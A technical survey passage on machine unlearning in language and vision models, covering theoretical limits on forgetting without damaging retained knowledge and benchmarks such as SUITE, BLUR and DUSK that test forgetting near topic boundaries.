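If the forget gradient $g_f$ is a linear combination of the retain gradients $g_1,\dots,g_n$, then to first order no step can lower the forget loss while leaving every retain loss unchanged, as retain invariance requires.

This doesn't yet mean that forgetting causes damage, because a step might lower some of the retain losses instead of leaving them unchanged. A standard result on linear inequalities, Farkas' lemma, gives the exact condition. Every small step that forgets must raise at least one retain loss, to first order, if and only if

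$$-g_f=c_1g_1+\dots+c_ng_n\quad\text{with every }c_i\ge0 .$$

Suppose two retain questions have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. They span the plane, so every forget gradient lies in the subspace they span, but of the forget gradients below, only the last makes damage unavoidable.

| Forget gradient | Step that raises neither retain loss | Change in forget loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.2 |
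| (1, −1) | (−0.1, 0) | −0.1 |
| (−1, −1) | None that forgets | – |

The algebra holds for any differentiable model, including a language model, but it doesn't establish how often a forget gradient lies entirely inside the retain-gradient subspace. That subspace covers so few of a model's dimensions that this would happen only for a special reason, such as a retain question whose answer is the same fact.

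Cases where the forget gradient lies almost entirely in the subspace probably matter more. If the part outside the subspace has 1% of the gradient's full length, a retain-invariant step must be 100 times as long as a plain step to forget equally fast. The upper bound on drift from curvature grows with the square of the step length, so it becomes 10,000 times as large.

### The hardness measure κ

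A limit on step length makes "small" precise. *How Hard Can It Be?* asks whether a single step of length at most $R$ can lower the forget loss by at least $Q$ without raising the average retain loss:

$$g_f\cdot\Delta\le-Q,\qquad g_r\cdot\Delta\le0,\qquad \lVert\Delta\rVert\le R .$$

With both losses written so that lower is better, the paper's hardness measure is $\kappa=-g_f\cdot g_r$, which is positive when the gradients conflict. The theorem assumes that $Q\le R\lVert g_f\rVert$, so a step of the permitted length could forget enough if retention didn't matter. Under that assumption, no step satisfies all three conditions if and only if

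$$\kappa>\kappa_2=\sqrt{\lVert g_r\rVert^2\lVert g_f\rVert^2-\frac{Q^2\lVert g_r\rVert^2}{R^2}} .$$

GRU removes the component of the forget gradient $g_f$ that lies along the retain gradient $g_r$. When the two gradients conflict, this gives the direction that lowers the forget loss fastest without damaging retained knowledge. If $\theta$ is the angle between $g_r$ and $-g_f$, a step of length $R$ in that direction lowers the forget loss by $R\lVert g_f\rVert\sin\theta$. Damage is unavoidable when the developer requires a larger reduction from a step of that length.

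Let $g_r=(2,0)$, $g_f=(-4,3)$ and $R=0.1$. Then $\kappa=8$, and the outcome depends on how much forgetting the developer wants from one step:

| Required drop $Q$ | Threshold $\kappa_2$ | Best possible change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.17 | −0.046 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 6 | +0.056 |

A developer who needs a drop of 0.4 could take two steps of 0.2 and recompute the gradients between them. The damage is therefore unavoidable only for a single step with a given $Q$ and $R$.

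The condition also concerns the average retain loss. If the average must rise, the loss must rise on at least one retain example. The converse does not hold, because when retain gradients cancel in the average, $\kappa$ does not reflect the damage to individual examples.

The paper's algorithm, hardness-aware multi-objective unlearning (HAMU), is based on this result. At each step, HAMU seeks the update that is best for the retain loss among those that forget by at least $Q$, and it stops when $\kappa$ exceeds $\kappa_2$. With the paper's usual settings and two gradients of length 1, it stops only when their cosine is below about −0.87. Xiao and colleagues measured an average cosine of −0.40 on WMDP. At that value, a harmless step still makes 92% as much progress as a plain one.

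The main experiments used a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The forget set began as one complete class, and the experimenters replaced between 0% and 100% of it with images from the whole collection. Across five mixtures, $\kappa$ correlated with the replaced share at about 0.99. At 75%, only HAMU noticeably improved either forgetting or retention without harming the other, and at 100% even HAMU's forgetting version damaged retention. In a longer run at 50%, $\kappa$ rose as unlearning progressed and crossed the threshold around the time the model's gains began to reverse.

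The paper tested a language model, Llama-2-7B, on two versions of TOFU, one of which had paraphrases of the forget examples in its retain set. $\kappa$ was 0.00061 with the paraphrases and 0.00040 without them. In both versions, HAMU still raised the next-token loss on the forget set and lowered the average retain loss. The experiment supports $\kappa$ as a signal of difficulty but doesn't show a case of unavoidable damage. The lower average retain loss may also hide worse answers to the paraphrases.

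### When forgetting overpowers retention

Many steps can carry the model away from its original parameters even if a single step is harmless. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (Chang and Khanna, 2026) studies this using linear stability analysis, which asks whether a small displacement from a starting point shrinks or grows over many steps.

They start from a model at which every training example has a gradient of zero, and describe the loss around it by curvature alone. If $w$ is the displacement from that model, one step of gradient ascent on forget data and descent on retain data gives

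$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\big[(1-\alpha)H_r w-\alpha H_f w\big].$$

Here $H_r$ and $H_f$ are the average curvature matrices of the retain and forget examples in the current batch, and $\alpha$ is the weight on forgetting. Suppose there is one parameter, both curvatures are 2, and $\eta=0.1$. With $\alpha=0.1$, each step multiplies the displacement by 0.84, so the model returns to its starting point. With $\alpha=0.6$, the factor is 1.04, and the displacement grows about 50-fold in 100 steps. Chang and Khanna count this divergence as successful forgetting.

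Random batches provide a second way to diverge. Suppose each step multiplies the displacement by either 0.2 or 1.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 0.9, but the average squared factor is 1.3, so the mean squared displacement grows. Chang and Khanna prove that it grows without limit if

$$\eta\,(s_r+s_f)\,\lambda_{\max}(D)\ge\sqrt2\,\sigma,\qquad s_r=(1-\alpha)\,n_f\sqrt{\tfrac{n_r-B}{B}},\qquad s_f=\alpha\,n_r\sqrt{\tfrac{n_f-B}{B}} .$$

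The sets have $n_r$ and $n_f$ examples, and $B$ is the batch size. The terms $s_r$ and $s_f$ represent the noise from drawing retain and forget batches at random. $D$ is a weighted average of the retain and forget curvatures, and $\lambda_{\max}(D)$ is its curvature in the steepest direction. The coherence $\sigma$ compares the mixed curvatures of all retain–forget pairs. If every pair curved equally along the same single direction, $\sigma$ would equal the number of pairs, and it falls as the directions diverge. (In introducing an earlier version of the measure, the paper describes values close to 1 as strong alignment, which contradicts the definition.)

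With 50 examples on each side, $\alpha=0.1$, $\eta=0.5$ and a steepest curvature of 2, the theorem predicts divergence for $\sigma$ up to about 71 with batches of 10, and up to about 247 with batches of 1. With all 50 examples in each batch, there is no randomness and the condition never holds. A companion theorem shows that below a second threshold, some set of curvatures makes the model return, but it doesn't show that every model below that threshold returns.

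Divergence is weak evidence of clean separation. The starting point is also a minimum of the retain losses, so a model that moves away from it will often get worse on retained examples too. Clean forgetting needs a direction in which the forget losses curve and the retain losses are flat, and crossing the threshold doesn't show that one exists. In the example above, $s_r$ makes up nine tenths of $s_r+s_f$, so noise in the retain updates could cause most of the divergence. The mean can also grow because of a few extreme runs, as in the example with factors of 0.2 and 1.6, where a typical run shrinks.

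The predicted boundary closely matched simulations with artificial curvatures. Chang and Khanna then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with added noise to make it memorise more individual detail. After 450 steps of unlearning, the loss on the forget images was 5.6 with the most noise and 2.5 with the least, although individual runs varied by about 2. They conclude that memorised details are easier to forget because the examples share fewer steep directions. They did not test a language model, and acknowledge that word-for-word memorisation in such models may work differently. The result describes the long run but is still local, because it relies on an approximation around one minimum.

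### The cost of moving a pretrained model

If the retain loss curves upwards in every direction, damage can be unavoidable for steps of any length. Suppose the average retain loss is at its minimum and has constant curvature $\lambda$ in every direction. Moving a distance $s$ then raises the retain loss by $\lambda s^2/2$. To first order, lowering the forget loss by $Q$ requires moving at least $Q/\lVert g_f\rVert$, where $g_f$ is the gradient of the forget loss, so the retain loss must rise by at least $\lambda Q^2/(2\lVert g_f\rVert^2)$.

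A bound from October 2026 applies this reasoning to pretrained knowledge, which a model acquires in its original training. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, use two scores, such as the average log-probability of correct answers. One covers the target and the other covers "held-out" concepts that the model should keep. The model $\theta_0$ must lower its target score by $\gamma$ to count as having forgotten. The proof makes three assumptions about a neighbourhood of $\theta_0$:

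1. Moving the parameters by a distance $s$ changes the target score by at most $Ks$. A model that has forgotten is therefore at least $\gamma/K$ away.
2. The held-out score has a gradient of length at most $\varepsilon_0$ at $\theta_0$. To first order, a move of distance $s$ can improve it by at most $\varepsilon_0 s$.
3. Every move of distance $s$ leaves the held-out score at least $\mu s^2/2$ below its first-order prediction.

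The retention cost, meaning the fall in the held-out score, is then at least $\mu s^2/2-\varepsilon_0s$. If $\varepsilon_0<\mu\gamma/(2K)$, this is positive at every distance that achieves forgetting, and it is lowest at the minimum distance $\gamma/K$. So

$$\text{retention cost}\ge\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}>0 .$$

Suppose $\gamma=2$, which cuts the typical probability per token of the target answers to about 14% of its former value. With $K=10$, $\mu=2$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.1$, the model must move at least 0.2, and the held-out score must fall by at least 0.02. Doubling $\gamma$ to 4 raises this minimum fall sixfold, to 0.12.

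The argument depends most on the third assumption, which cannot fully hold for a standard transformer language model. Each attention layer multiplies its vectors by a "value" matrix and later by an "output" matrix. Scaling the first up and the second down by the same factor changes the parameters but not the predictions, so the held-out score doesn't fall. This counterexample, which is not in the paper, applies in any ball around $\theta_0$ large enough to contain a model that has forgotten.

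Rescaling the matrices doesn't remove the target either, so one could restrict the assumption to changes that do remove it. The assumption would then be almost the same as the theorem's conclusion. Chew and colleagues call the assumption strong and present the bound as conditional. Even if all three assumptions hold, a model outside the neighbourhood might separate the target from everything else.

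### Why fine-tuned knowledge escapes the bound

Now suppose a developer fine-tuned $\theta_0$ on the target facts to obtain $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. Subtracting the fine-tuning change from $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ restores $\theta_0$, which lacks those facts. Chew and colleagues measure the retention cost relative to $\theta_0$, so it is exactly zero. This result holds without any of the three assumptions.

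However, going back to $\theta_0$ also removes everything else that the fine-tuning taught. In TOFU, that includes the 180 or more invented authors in the retain set, so the loss of retained knowledge would be large when measured against $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. The proof for pretrained knowledge also does not depend on how the model acquired the target, so the same bound would hold around $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ if the assumptions held there. Fine-tuning guarantees only that a model exists with the original abilities and without the target, and an unlearning method still has to find that model.

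Chew and colleagues tested whether this difference matters in two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones added by fine-tuning. Under NPO with identical settings, performance on the fine-tuned targets collapsed within the first pass through the data, while pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods removed almost nothing or destroyed the model.

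These curves show that fine-tuned knowledge is easier to suppress than pretrained knowledge, but they don't show that suppressing pretrained knowledge causes the loss of retained knowledge described in the theorem. Both the fine-tuning and the unlearning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and fine-tuning the whole model might give different results.

Their scores on real concepts also show that unlearning doesn't always measurably reduce retained performance. SCRUB, a method that pushes predictions on forget data away from the original model's and keeps those on retain data close, did best on Qwen3-VL. The average score over six kinds of forget question fell from 73 to 16, while the average over the matching retain questions rose from 71 to 75. Some of that gain may come from training on the question formats, and the model still correctly answered 41% of the text-only multiple-choice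 questions about the targets. These accuracies don't refute the theorem, which covers smooth scores near the original model, but they suggest that retained performance had more room to improve than the second assumption allows.

Six of the eight earlier image-and-text benchmarks that Chew and colleagues compare add their target knowledge by fine-tuning, and TOFU does the same for text. A method that mostly reverses recent training can score well on such a benchmark and do much worse on facts from pretraining. TOFU's results on real authors and world facts may therefore understate the damage from removing pretrained knowledge. Its questions about the other invented authors are a harder test, since the model learned about those authors in the same fine-tuning as the targets.

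### Forgetting without the retained data

Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain loss use only the trained model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that such forget-only methods cannot, in general, match the retrained reference. The retrained model is a suitable solution, but these methods lack the information needed to find it, and smaller steps or more computation cannot supply that information.

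Suppose two training collections differ only in the *Courier* article, which gives the cause of the Challenger accident in one collection but not in the other. Suppose also that training happens to produce the same model from both, and the developer then removes the *Herald* article. The retrained reference should still be able to give the cause in the first case but not in the second. A forget-only method receives the same model and the same article in both cases, so it must produce the same distribution of results. That distribution cannot be close to both references, because they are very different.

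The proof needs a learner that produces such collisions. A simple one takes numbers labelled positive or negative and returns the smallest number labelled positive. It returns 3 whether the positives are 3 and 5 or 3 and 9. Once 3 is removed, the correct answer is 5 in the first case and 9 in the second.

Radić and colleagues also require the method to leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to remove. Otherwise, it could satisfy the definition by always returning the same useless result. Suppose that, with nothing to remove, the method's output stays within 1 of the model it was given with 95% probability. Each reference then has at most 5% of its probability outside its own region, 4 to 6 or 8 to 10. These regions don't overlap, so the forget-only output has at least 50% of its probability outside one of them. That is at least 10 times the corresponding reference's probability,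 so with $\delta=0$ in the earlier definition of unlearning, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\log 10\approx2.3$.

The gap has no upper limit for some learners, such as the hard-margin support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Removing a single example can change its parameters by an arbitrarily large amount in one case but not in the other. If the method adds a fixed amount of Gaussian noise to its output, no finite $\varepsilon$ works for every data set.

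A learner can avoid this result by storing more information about its training data. In the extreme case, a model that contains a copy of the data can always compute the result of retraining. Radić and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information about the training data that a model must hold to support later removals. In the version for the threshold learner, with 1,000 examples among a million possible positions, the ordinary output carries about 10 bits of information about the data. Supporting the exact removal of up to 100 examples takes about 1,000 bits, because each removal can expose another boundary point that the ordinary output doesn't record.

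These are worst-case bounds, so a forget-only method may still succeed on a particular model and request. Radić and colleagues tested no language models and leave modern architectures to future work. Large language models memorise a lot, which makes exact collisions less likely, but a method such as gradient ascent wouldn't necessarily use the stored information. The theorem also applies only to untraining, because a developer who wants to remove the cause itself would compare the result with a different reference.

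A retain loss supplies some of the missing information, but a small retain set can still omit what the method needs. If the retain set leaves out the *Courier* article, the method can receive the same model, forget set and retain set for two different training collections, even though each collection requires a different result.

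## Testing with questions near the boundary

A sparse retain set also limits what an evaluator can find. Repeating the training questions reveals little about how the model responds to other ways of asking for the target, or to questions about related facts. To test near the boundary, an evaluator asks for the target in unfamiliar ways to detect under-forgetting, and asks about similar things that aren't part of it to detect over-forgetting.

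Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built an unusually detailed test of this kind, with the Challenger disaster as its main example. They start from the premise that the facts to forget form a short list, though people can ask for each one in countless ways, while nobody can list all the facts to keep. Their dataset, SUITE ("Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events"), has training and test questions for both sets of facts.

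### The questions in SUITE

SUITE has four forget topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness, and the conservatorship of Britney Spears, a 13-year legal guardianship. The last two require a model to forget sensitive details about a person and keep the rest. Each topic has 25 target facts, which Gemini 3 Pro extracted and the researchers checked with ChatGPT and by hand. Three kinds of question test each fact:

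- A direct question names the topic: "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"
- A reverse question supplies the fact and asks for the topic: "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"
- An indirect question describes the topic without naming it: "After how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?"

Methods may train on direct and reverse questions, but indirect questions appear only in the test. Every question has ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. One language model wrote the training versions and another wrote the test versions, so that a method can't succeed by recognising one model's writing style.

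A fact counts as forgotten only if no version of any question elicits it. Each fact is tested at least 45 times, with and without some retain questions placed first. This standard is strict, because if each of 45 attempts had an independent 2% chance of success, the fact would count as known 60% of the time.

On the retain side, SUITE arranges related subjects in 16 tiers of decreasing closeness to the target and adds three further kinds of question:

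| Retain questions | Examples for the Challenger topic |
|---|---|
| Tier 0 | The shuttle itself, apart from the disaster, such as the year of its first flight |
| Tiers 1–10 | The Columbia disaster, the Apollo 1 fire, Chernobyl, the Hindenburg, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge |
| Tiers 11–15 (test only) | The Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Apollo 11, the International Space Station |
| Same form | How many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres |
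| Same word | The depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest point of the Mariana Trench in the Pacific |
| General knowledge | The year of Julius Caesar's assassination |

SUITE uses different questions for training and testing. Its retain score is the average accuracy over all retain test questions, each asked in a single wording, whereas it measures forgetting by the worst case.

### What an easier test missed

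Peleg and colleagues examined what these additions reveal by cutting SUITE down to the design of LKF, an earlier benchmark of lesser-known historical facts. The reduced version has only direct forget questions and retain questions from tiers 1–5, and its retain test paraphrases the training questions. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on this version with several methods, then gave the resulting models both the reduced and full tests.

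NPO looked successful only on the reduced test, where the model still gave 16% of the target facts, down from 92%, and its retain score rose from 27.7% to 76.5%. On the full test, the model gave 96% of the facts under at least one wording, and its accuracy on new questions from the same five retain tiers fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. Training with the retain loss had taught the model the answers to its training questions, including many it hadn't known before, but the model had lost neighbouring facts.

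Every method also lowered the model's score on tier 0, the questions about the shuttle itself, which the reduced training set left out. The original model answered 44% of these questions, and four of the six methods brought that to zero. After training with one of those four, the model refused to say when Challenger first flew, although the original model had correctly answered 1983. The methods removed knowledge of both the shuttle and its accident because the developer had not marked the boundary between them.

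After RMU training on the reduced set, the model produced gibberish for all ten test questions that used the word "Challenger" in an unrelated sense, including one about the letters in the word. When the researchers wrote the word with a lowercase "c", the model gave readable answers, so it had apparently learned to react to one spelling. It also answered the reverse questions, which don't contain that word, for all 25 facts.

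### Better data or a better algorithm

Peleg and colleagues then trained the same model on the full SUITE training set. The table gives the percentage of Challenger facts that at least one wording brought out, followed by the average retain score. Before unlearning, these were 100 and 51.1. The PDU method treats retention as a constraint on forgetting. JensUn is the predecessor of JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues propose.

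| Method | Trained on the reduced set | Trained on SUITE |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 16 / 23.8 | 4 / 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 / 40.8 | 12 / 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 / 39.5 | 36 / 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 / 46.9 | 100 / 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 / 45.7 | 0 / 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 / 47.1 | 0 / 50.5 |

They conclude that the choice of training data matters at least as much as the choice of method. The results for gradient difference support this best, since changing the data improved forgetting and almost doubled retention. For NPO, the change improved forgetting but not retention. Part of NPO's gain came from pairing each forget question with a retain question of the same format during training. Without pairing, 28% of the facts remained.

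Most of the large drops come from reverse questions. The answer to every reverse question is the topic itself, so a model can pass all 25 just by no longer naming Challenger. NPO's score on them fell from 92% to zero once the training set included such questions. Indirect questions test generalisation better, because they were not in any method's training set. On direct and indirect questions combined, the improvement was smaller, from 28% to 12% for NPO and from 24% to 20% for PDU.

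The way the researchers tuned the methods also favours SUITE. They chose the settings for the SUITE runs using scores on these same Challenger questions, and the settings for the other runs using the reduced test. They kept these settings for the remaining topics, which makes those a fairer test. On one of them, the Salem witch trials, SUITE's training data did not make up for the weaker algorithms. After Llama had unlearned all four topics in turn, with SUITE's data for each, NPO left 80% of the facts about Salem recoverable, gradient difference 76% and PDU 72%, compared with 24% for JensUn and none for JensUn++.

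The algorithm mattered even with poor data. JensUn++ trained on the reduced set did better on both scores than NPO or PDU trained on SUITE. But it answered no tier-0 questions correctly, whereas with SUITE's data it answered 36% correctly, down from 44% before unlearning. On this evidence, an algorithm can limit how far damage spreads, but only training examples can mark the shuttle's first flight as outside the target.

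RMU stayed at 100% with either training set. The strongest setting Peleg and colleagues tried still left 76% of the facts and reduced MMLU accuracy to chance. Yüce and colleagues got good results from RMU on TOFU's paraphrased questions, so the failure may be specific to knowledge from pretraining or to reverse and indirect questions.

### Training a model to refuse

JensUn++ trains the model to answer forget questions with a fixed sentence, which for Llama is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." On retain questions, it trains the model to keep its predictions close to the original model's. Both losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as Forgetting-MarI does. Both also put half their weight on the first token, because an early mistake affects the tokens after it.

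A model can learn to begin with a refusal but still give the answer when someone supplies the answer's first word. In half the training cases, JensUn++ therefore places the start of the true answer before the refusal. For a three-token answer, it supplies one token in 27% of cases, two in 14% and all three in 9%. Without this step, the training loss still fell almost to zero, but 48% of the Challenger facts could still be recovered, compared with none when the step was included.

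JensUn++ also rescales the forget loss so that its gradient at the model's output is similar in length to that of the retain loss. Without this rescaling, the forget loss dominates early in training and the retain loss dominates later.

After the four topics were unlearned one after another with JensUn++, 3% of the facts could still be recovered from each of three models, which had 3 to 9 billion parameters. Retain scores fell by one to three points, and Tier 0 scores fell more, by 2.7 to 9.4 points. JensUn++ also produced readable refusals, while JensUn answered between 73% and 92% of forget questions with gibberish.

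It is less clear how much each kind of retain question contributes. Peleg and colleagues call the same-word questions essential for a precise boundary, but accuracy on such questions was higher when JensUn++'s training left them out (68%) than when it included them (62%). They suggest that tier 0 already contains the word "Challenger" often enough.

### Prompts that mix the two sides

SUITE scores a forget question and a retain question separately, but a real prompt may contain both. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) joins questions from TOFU's forget and retain sets into single prompts. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) extends this to Harry Potter, WMDP and RWKU. One *BLUR* prompt asks what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised and then asks for the name of a kingdom in Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials*. A model that has forgotten only Harry Potter should still answer the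 second question.

The score was the share of the original model's answer to the retain question that reappeared, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. On Harry Potter, after gradient ascent, the score was 0.31 when the retain question was asked alone and 0.14 in the combined prompt. On RWKU, after NPO, it fell from 0.19 to 0.05.

The size of this effect is uncertain because Hu and colleagues report no score for the original model on the combined prompts. Any model may answer more briefly or in different words when asked two questions at once. In one of their examples, the original model states Euler's theorem differently in response to the two prompts, which would lower its score without any loss of knowledge.

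Another of their tests, which has a better control, replaces one wrong choice in an MMLU question on an unrelated subject with a term from the forget texts. In a question about abstract algebra, for instance, the number 2 becomes "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7% with RMU but changed by no more than two points with the other methods that Hu and colleagues report, so the altered questions were not harder in themselves. Thaker and colleagues had found a similar drop earlier. Together with the gibberish about Challenger Deep, these results suggest that RMU often responds to the presence of a word rather than the meaning of the question.

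Joined questions are still an easy case, since a reader can see where one ends and the next begins. Hu and colleagues also give a harder example: botulinum toxin can be used as a weapon, but doctors also use it, as Botox, to treat migraines. Whether a model that has unlearned biological weapons should answer a question about Botox depends on where the developer wants to draw the line, which neither set of questions specifies.

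### Facts that both sets contain

In the earlier example, the *Herald* and the *Courier* both gave the cause of the accident, so removing the *Herald* should have left that fact in place. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) recreates this situation with 120 invented professors, described in five documents that each have their own style, such as an interview or a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 of its own. The unlearning method has to remove one document's wording and its 12 professors from the model but keep the 60 professors that the other documents also describe.

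They trained Llama-3-8B on all five documents and tested nine unlearning methods. The first three columns of the table show word overlap with the correct answers, and the last shows the average score on six general tests. A task vector is the change in parameters from further training on the forget document, and the method subtracts this change from the model.

| Model | Forget-only facts | Shared facts | Retain-only facts | General tests |
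|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |

Eight of the nine methods damaged the shared facts more than the retain-only facts, although four other documents still supported the shared facts. The ninth, RMU, damaged both about equally. General ability hardly changed, so tests of general ability alone would not have revealed most of the damage.

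Some of the damage comes from the experiment's stopping rule. Jeung and colleagues continued unlearning until the score on retain-only facts fell below 70, so every method had to show a substantial loss there. They checked the score only after each full pass through the data, and by then several methods had fallen to about 50. The methods therefore can't be ranked fairly by their retain scores. The forget-only scores are harder to attribute to the stopping rule, because even after this much damage no method came near the retrained model's 5.2.

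The nine methods also have no explicit way to separate shared facts from the rest. Forgetting-MarI has one, but Jeung and colleagues did not test it.

### The limits of asking questions

Deciding whether an answer reveals a fact takes judgement, and Peleg and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3.5-35B, as the judge. Its decisions on gibberish differed from those of human readers in only 4 of 278 cases. It was much less reliable when it compared the quality of two answers. Swapping the order of the answers produced conflicting verdicts for 55% of pairs, excluding those it called a tie in both orders. People also found this comparison hard.

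They rely on an earlier validation of the judge for the most important decision here, whether an answer gives away the target or shows that retained knowledge survives. Rare errors matter under worst-case scoring. If a judge wrongly reported a leak in 1% of answers, with errors independent of each other, it would mark 36% of forgotten facts as known after 45 attempts. The scores of zero for JensUn++ suggest that the judge seldom makes this mistake with plain refusals, but they don't measure its accuracy on garbled or half-correct answers.

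The retain side has too few questions to support strong claims about any one region. Tier 0 has 25 test questions on Challenger, and the original model answered 11 of them correctly. Even if a method preserved all 11, it could have destroyed up to 24% of what the model knew about the shuttle, at the 95% confidence level and assuming the 11 are a random sample of that knowledge. And because the score counts correct answers, it doesn't change if a model loses one fact and learns another.

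The tiers reflect how another model ranked closeness, with human corrections. SUITE puts Chernobyl in tier 3 and Apollo 11 in tier 14, but the model under test may connect the shuttle more closely with Apollo 11. Peleg and colleagues recommend using the target model to find related topics. That would help with topics the model can name, but Chang and Lee's results suggest that questions with the same form may be at greater risk.

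A refusal also doesn't show whether unlearning removed a fact or only suppressed it. Peleg and colleagues took models that had unlearned all four topics at once and trained them further on the retain questions alone, which don't contain the target facts. With JensUn++, the share of facts that could be retrieved rose from 8% to 11% on Llama and from zero to 23% on Ministral, a 3-billion-parameter model. Ministral had therefore retained almost a quarter of the facts despite its perfect refusals. JensUn++ was still the most resistant of the methods they tested. Auditing a model's hidden states is a way to look for such knowledge without further training.

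Hu and colleagues found a similar recovery after training on text that contained no answers. After gradient ascent on WMDP, the model's output had an overlap of 0.12 with the original answers to the forget-set questions. This rose to 0.15 after training on meaningless filler text, 0.17 after general college biology, and 0.31 after text loosely related to the target. Gradient ascent had badly garbled the model's output, so some of the rise may come from restored fluency rather than recovered facts.

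It is also unclear whether a refusal is the right result. A model retrained without the forget set would probably guess, and its guess might be false and harmful. A refusal avoids this, but Hu and colleagues point out that it may reveal what the developer removed. It also differs from the retrained model's behaviour, so JensUn++ can pass SUITE but fail a comparison with a retrained model.

### What would refute each criterion

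One answer to a test question can refute a claim of clean forgetting, but no number of questions can prove it. Other criteria require access to gradients, hidden vectors or a retrained model. The table below omits signals such as gradient similarity and the distance between representations, because they are not by themselves claims that an observation could refute.

| Criterion | What it claims | An observation that would refute it |
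|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | The model behaves like one trained without the forget set | A test reliably separates the two, for example because only the retrained model can name the O-ring |
| Boundary defined by questions | No wording brings out the target, and everything else survives | One riddle elicits "73 seconds", or the model no longer knows that Challenger first flew in 1983 |
| Marginal information | Forget text adds at most a stated number of bits to the model's outputs | An observer guesses which distribution a token came from more often than that number allows |
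| Deducibility | The target no longer follows from what the model knows | The model still gives a set of facts that together imply the target |
| No conflict with the average retain gradient | A small step does not raise the average retain loss | The optimizer's finished step has a positive dot product with that gradient |
| Retain invariance | A small step changes no retain loss to first order | For one retain example, halving a small step halves the change in loss instead of quartering it |
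| Linear deletion | No linear classifier can tell the forgotten classes apart | A classifier trained on the edited vectors beats chance on new inputs |
| Localisation | The method changes only the parameters that store the target | In a model with planted knowledge, the method also changes parameters outside the planted ones |
| Independence from the next token | Hidden vectors reveal nothing about the next forget token | A decoder predicts forget tokens it did not train on better than their frequencies allow |
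| Irreversible forgetting | Brief further training does not restore the target | The answers return after training on unrelated text |
| Local impossibility | Every small step that forgets raises some retain loss | One small step lowers the forget loss and raises no retain loss, to first order |
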